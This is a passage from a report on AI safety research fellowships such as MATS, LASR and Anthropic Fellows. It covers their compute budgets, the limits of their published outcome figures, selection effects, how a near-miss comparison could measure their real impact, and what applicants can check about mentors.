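The OpenAI figure shows how much a well-funded researcher can use, which is probably far more than a newcomer needs. OpenAI also runs its own models, so its real costs are presumably below list prices, while a fellow pays close to list price. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated how fast its researchers' use was growing, also at list prices. Fellowship budgets haven't grown anywhere near that fast, so the gap between what OpenAI researchers and fellows can use may be widening.

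### Where money makes the difference

A newcomer can usually use savings or a small grant to pay for interpretability experiments on small models, short fine-tuning projects and simple API tests. More money would probably not help much until they have learned to choose and run experiments well. Large training runs are a bad way to learn this because each mistake costs more and takes longer to show up, so the researcher gets fewer attempts. But large runs do teach skills that AI companies look for, such as training a model across many GPUs, and those are hard to practice on a few hundred dollars.

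A fellowship's budget matters much more for someone who already knows what they want to test and needs to run reinforcement learning on a large model, long agent tests across many models, or AI agents that conduct their own experiments. The budget covers work that a typical small grant wouldn't, although the fellow still has to ration it. Gelles and colleagues similarly found that the researchers most worried about compute were already using a lot of it.

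Deadlines also make compute more valuable. A researcher could get the same 11,808 GPU-hours from four GPUs in about four months or from one GPU in about sixteen. Someone working alone with enough money to live on can sometimes accept the slower option, or wait for one experiment's results before paying for the next. A fellow with twelve weeks to produce a paper has to run more experiments at once, so part of a fellowship's compute budget goes toward meeting the program's own deadline.

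## Whether fellowships produce results or select people who would succeed anyway

Most fellows go on to publish research or work in AI safety, and the programs cite this as evidence of their value. But a fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty has picked people who would probably have done well elsewhere. Some of their success therefore comes from whom the program admits rather than what it does for them, which is called a selection effect. The program's counterfactual effect is the difference between how its fellows did and how the same people would have done without it.

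### The programs' own figures

Most of the published figures come from calls for applications, and few of them include the number of people behind the percentage.

| Source | Result | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, job advertisement, early 2026 | Over 80% produced papers; over 40% received a full-time offer | Previous cohorts, number not given |
| Anthropic, call for January 2027 | Over 65% published work; over 35% joined Anthropic full-time | More than 200 fellows since early 2025; hiring figure covers past cohorts |
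| LASR Labs, call for Winter 2027 | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given |
| MATS, call for autumn 2026 | 80% work in AI safety or security | Alumni who graduated before 2025, number not given |
| MATS, website, late 2026 | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency and security | Alumni from before 2026, number not given |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% worked full-time on AI safety within 5 months | 36 fellows |

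Anthropic's percentages fell during 2026, but the program hasn't necessarily got worse. Some people turn down job offers, and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. The program also grew quickly, so many fellows finished recently and may still have papers on the way. Suppose 80% of 50 early fellows had published, and 60% of 150 later ones had by now. The overall rate would currently be 65% (130 of 200), even if the later group eventually reached 80% too.

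Data from MATS suggest that fellows can take a long time to publish. MATS's unsigned analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists how many fellows from each cohort had at least one publication. In the summer 2024 cohort and its extension, 57 of 75 people (76%) had one. In the winter 2026 cohort, 12 of 87 (14%) did, but they had had only about six months to publish.

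The same delay probably explains why the MATS employment figure fell from 80% to 75%. The newer figure includes people who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find work.

"Working in AI safety" doesn't always mean having a job, either. In the spring 2024 extension, a third of the fellows were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and only 6% worked at technical safety organizations. Another 17% had not found employment by that December. LASR reports the highest percentage in the table but doesn't say how many alumni it counted, how it learned what they were doing or how long after the program it checked.

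More than one program can also count the same success, such as when someone does SPAR, then MATS, then gets a job. Chris Clay collected profiles of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 80% now work in AI safety. He also found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and the training program ARENA.

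None of these figures comes with a comparison group. As of 2026, 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS, LASR, SPAR, Astra and Anthropic Fellows, had published nothing about what happened to similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Kidd says Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it has not published those investigations.

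### What alumni think would have happened

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 people responded, a response rate of 46%. MATS reported that 78% of them said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

That percentage is hard to interpret because it combines two quite different answers. Someone who says "possibly" may think the publication would most likely have happened anyway. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can publish without peer review. Only 8% of alumni said MATS had made their publication much better, while 10% said it had sped it up by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

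Of the people who answered the survey, 78% were working on AI alignment, either for an employer or independently. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably in the upper half of that range, since later counts by MATS gave 75–80%.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People with that much motivation would have been more likely than most to find another way into the field. But they might still have needed the mentor, and people willing to work unpaid for ten weeks may not be able to do it for a year.

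One of the alumni thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another said the program had slowed their involvement in AI safety. By contrast, the founder of Apollo Research said the organization would not exist without MATS. Kidd says MATS is preparing an updated impact analysis.

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed a wider group of a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced their careers (*The case for AI safety capacity building work*). More than 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project, meaning an effort to bring people into the field, as one of the most important factors, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. This is decent evidence that such projects influence people, but someone who would have entered the field anyway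 could still truthfully name the program they attended.

AI Safety Camp, a short program that introduces people to AI safety research, commissioned an assessment from Holton and Yagudin that produced a much lower estimate. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. The assessors were not entirely independent, because their firm's directors are alumni of the camp, but that makes such a modest estimate more believable.

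The 5–10% estimate is far below the other programs' 75–90% largely because it excludes people who would have become researchers anyway. The estimate for a selective full-time fellowship could be higher, because its fellows get more time and support, or lower, because more of them were already likely to become researchers.

### How a near-miss comparison works

A near-miss comparison looks at applicants just above an admission cut-off and those just below it. It has four steps:

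1. The program scores all its applicants on the same scale and admits those above a cut-off.
2. Researchers select a group who only just got in and a group who only just missed.
3. They choose an outcome in advance, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, and check it for everyone in both groups. Much of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so they don't have to rely on people answering a survey.
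4. The gap between the two groups is an estimate of what the program did for people near the cut-off.

A fuller version, called a regression discontinuity design, also uses the other applicants' scores. Researchers estimate how success rises with the score on each side of the cut-off, then measure the jump at the cut-off.

Both versions require the two groups to have been nearly equal at the start, which is plausible if scores are noisy. LawrenceC, an AI safety researcher, published one small test of this in 2023 in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest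 current ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The senior researcher had to guess the early ratings from memory. Knowing how people turned out probably made those guesses closer to the later ratings, so the first impressions may have been even less accurate.

Selection at MATS looks noisy as well. In an unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them. Mentors only rate people who were admitted, though, so the test may still help screen out much weaker applicants.

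This evidence counts slightly against the idea that fellowships just select people who would succeed anyway. But a program that can't rank its finalists accurately can still admit a strong group, because all the finalists are good.

The following example is invented. A program follows 40 people it only just admitted and 40 it only just rejected. Later, 24 of the admitted group (60%) and 18 of the rejected group (45%) work in AI safety. The program could advertise that 60% of these fellows entered the field, but its estimated effect is only 15 percentage points, because 45% of very similar people got there without it. The usual 95% margin of error is:

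1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.22

The gap is 15 points, give or take 22, so the program might have raised people's chances by as much as 37 points or lowered them by as much as 7. If ten programs of this size pooled their data and found the same rates, the margin of error would shrink to about 7 points, small enough to tell a 15-point effect from none.

MATS alone might have nearly enough applicants for this comparison. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and had about 63 more applicants on its waiting list. With the same invented rates of 60% and 45%, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 15 points. The comparison would make MATS look more effective than it is, because mentors had ranked the waitlisted applicants lower, but it would still be better evidence than any fellowship has published so far.

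Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may well join LASR or Astra instead. The gap in outcomes between them and the applicants MATS narrowly accepts would then partly compare MATS with other fellowships rather than with working alone. A study would have to record what each rejected applicant did next to learn how the independent researchers fared.

### What the programs reply

Kidd says MATS mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if they would have got there eventually. He expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within a few years, so starting a year sooner could matter a great deal. He also argues that the best applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as an immediate job offer from a leading safety organization.

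Helping people enter the field sooner is a reasonable goal, and a near-miss comparison could measure whether a fellowship does this. Researchers would compare how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field, as well as how many found one.

Critics have also suggested that MATS admit some of its best applicants by lottery, which would give much stronger evidence. Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors won't work with people they didn't pick. He adds that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm when time is short. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who gets in or take up mentors' time.

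ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programs, responded to public criticism in 2026 by publishing its impact assessment, including a response rate and the full cost of each successful outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

A few fellows may account for most of a program's value, which is a harder problem for the near-miss comparison. After the summer 2023 cohort, a MATS staff member thought it plausible that the top one to five people were responsible for most of the impact. Those people are rarely near the cut-off, so the comparison would miss whatever the program did for them. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The founder of Apollo may be right that he needed MATS, but other equally strong people may not have needed it.

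The comparison can therefore help a funder decide whether a program should take 60 or 70 people, but not whether the program should exist. It would be more useful to a typical newcomer, who is much more likely to be near the cut-off than far above it.

Some defenders also point out that selection is useful in itself, because employers have to assess hundreds of applicants and a fellowship does part of that work for them. Fellows benefit too, because a place at a selective program helps them get interviews even if they learn little there. An unsigned MATS summary of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents lists 32 alumni who credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger resume, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most cited of these four benefits, but the other three can help someone get hired without making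 them a better researcher. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

### More fellows, and how good they are

A fellowship can change who gets a job without adding anyone to the field. If a fellow beats an equally good applicant to a research post, the fellow benefits but AI safety gains little. How often this happens depends on the number of good applicants per post.

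Many fellows may not find jobs in the field. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which both run programs for people entering AI safety, expected around 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They estimated that the field already had a few thousand researchers. Some people do two or three fellowships, so the number of new researchers is lower, but the field would still have to grow very fast to employ most of them.

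According to Kairos and Constellation, research roles often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other roles, such as program manager, often attract no more than five. They also think each additional researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top 10%. They were announcing a program for people in non-research roles, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage of applicants for them. Still, a newcomer who would be equally happy running projects may have better prospects in one of those roles than in another research fellowship.

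It isn't clear whether fellows have got better as admission has become harder. One person who took part in MATS in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought the average had gone down slightly, though they remembered both more impressive people and more very weak ones in the earlier cohort. MATS's own unsigned analysis found that the average rating mentors gave stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. But mentors may expect more as the field advances, in which case the same rating now means better work.

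### What an applicant can check

An applicant can't run a near-miss comparison, but they can find out a fair amount about their prospective mentor. In the 2024 survey, MATS alumni generally got the least from mentors who had very little time for them or little mentoring experience. So it makes sense to ask how many hours a week the mentor will spend on the project, how many fellows will share that time, and who will help if the mentor is busy.

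The mentor's former fellows are a better guide than the program's average. Anthropic names the fellows and mentors behind some of its past projects. In one, Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng mentored two fellows whose AI agents found ways to steal $4.6 million from blockchain contracts. An applicant can read the paper, see what the fellows have done since, and ask them how much help they got. It also helps to contact a fellow who didn't publish, since programs seldom advertise those cases.

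This is harder at LASR, which had not named its Winter 2027 supervisors when it invited applications. Applicants could still look up earlier supervisors and their teams' papers.

In the MATS survey, 82% of alumni said other fellows had provided a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentors. So someone considering a remote program could ask former participants how often they talked to each other.
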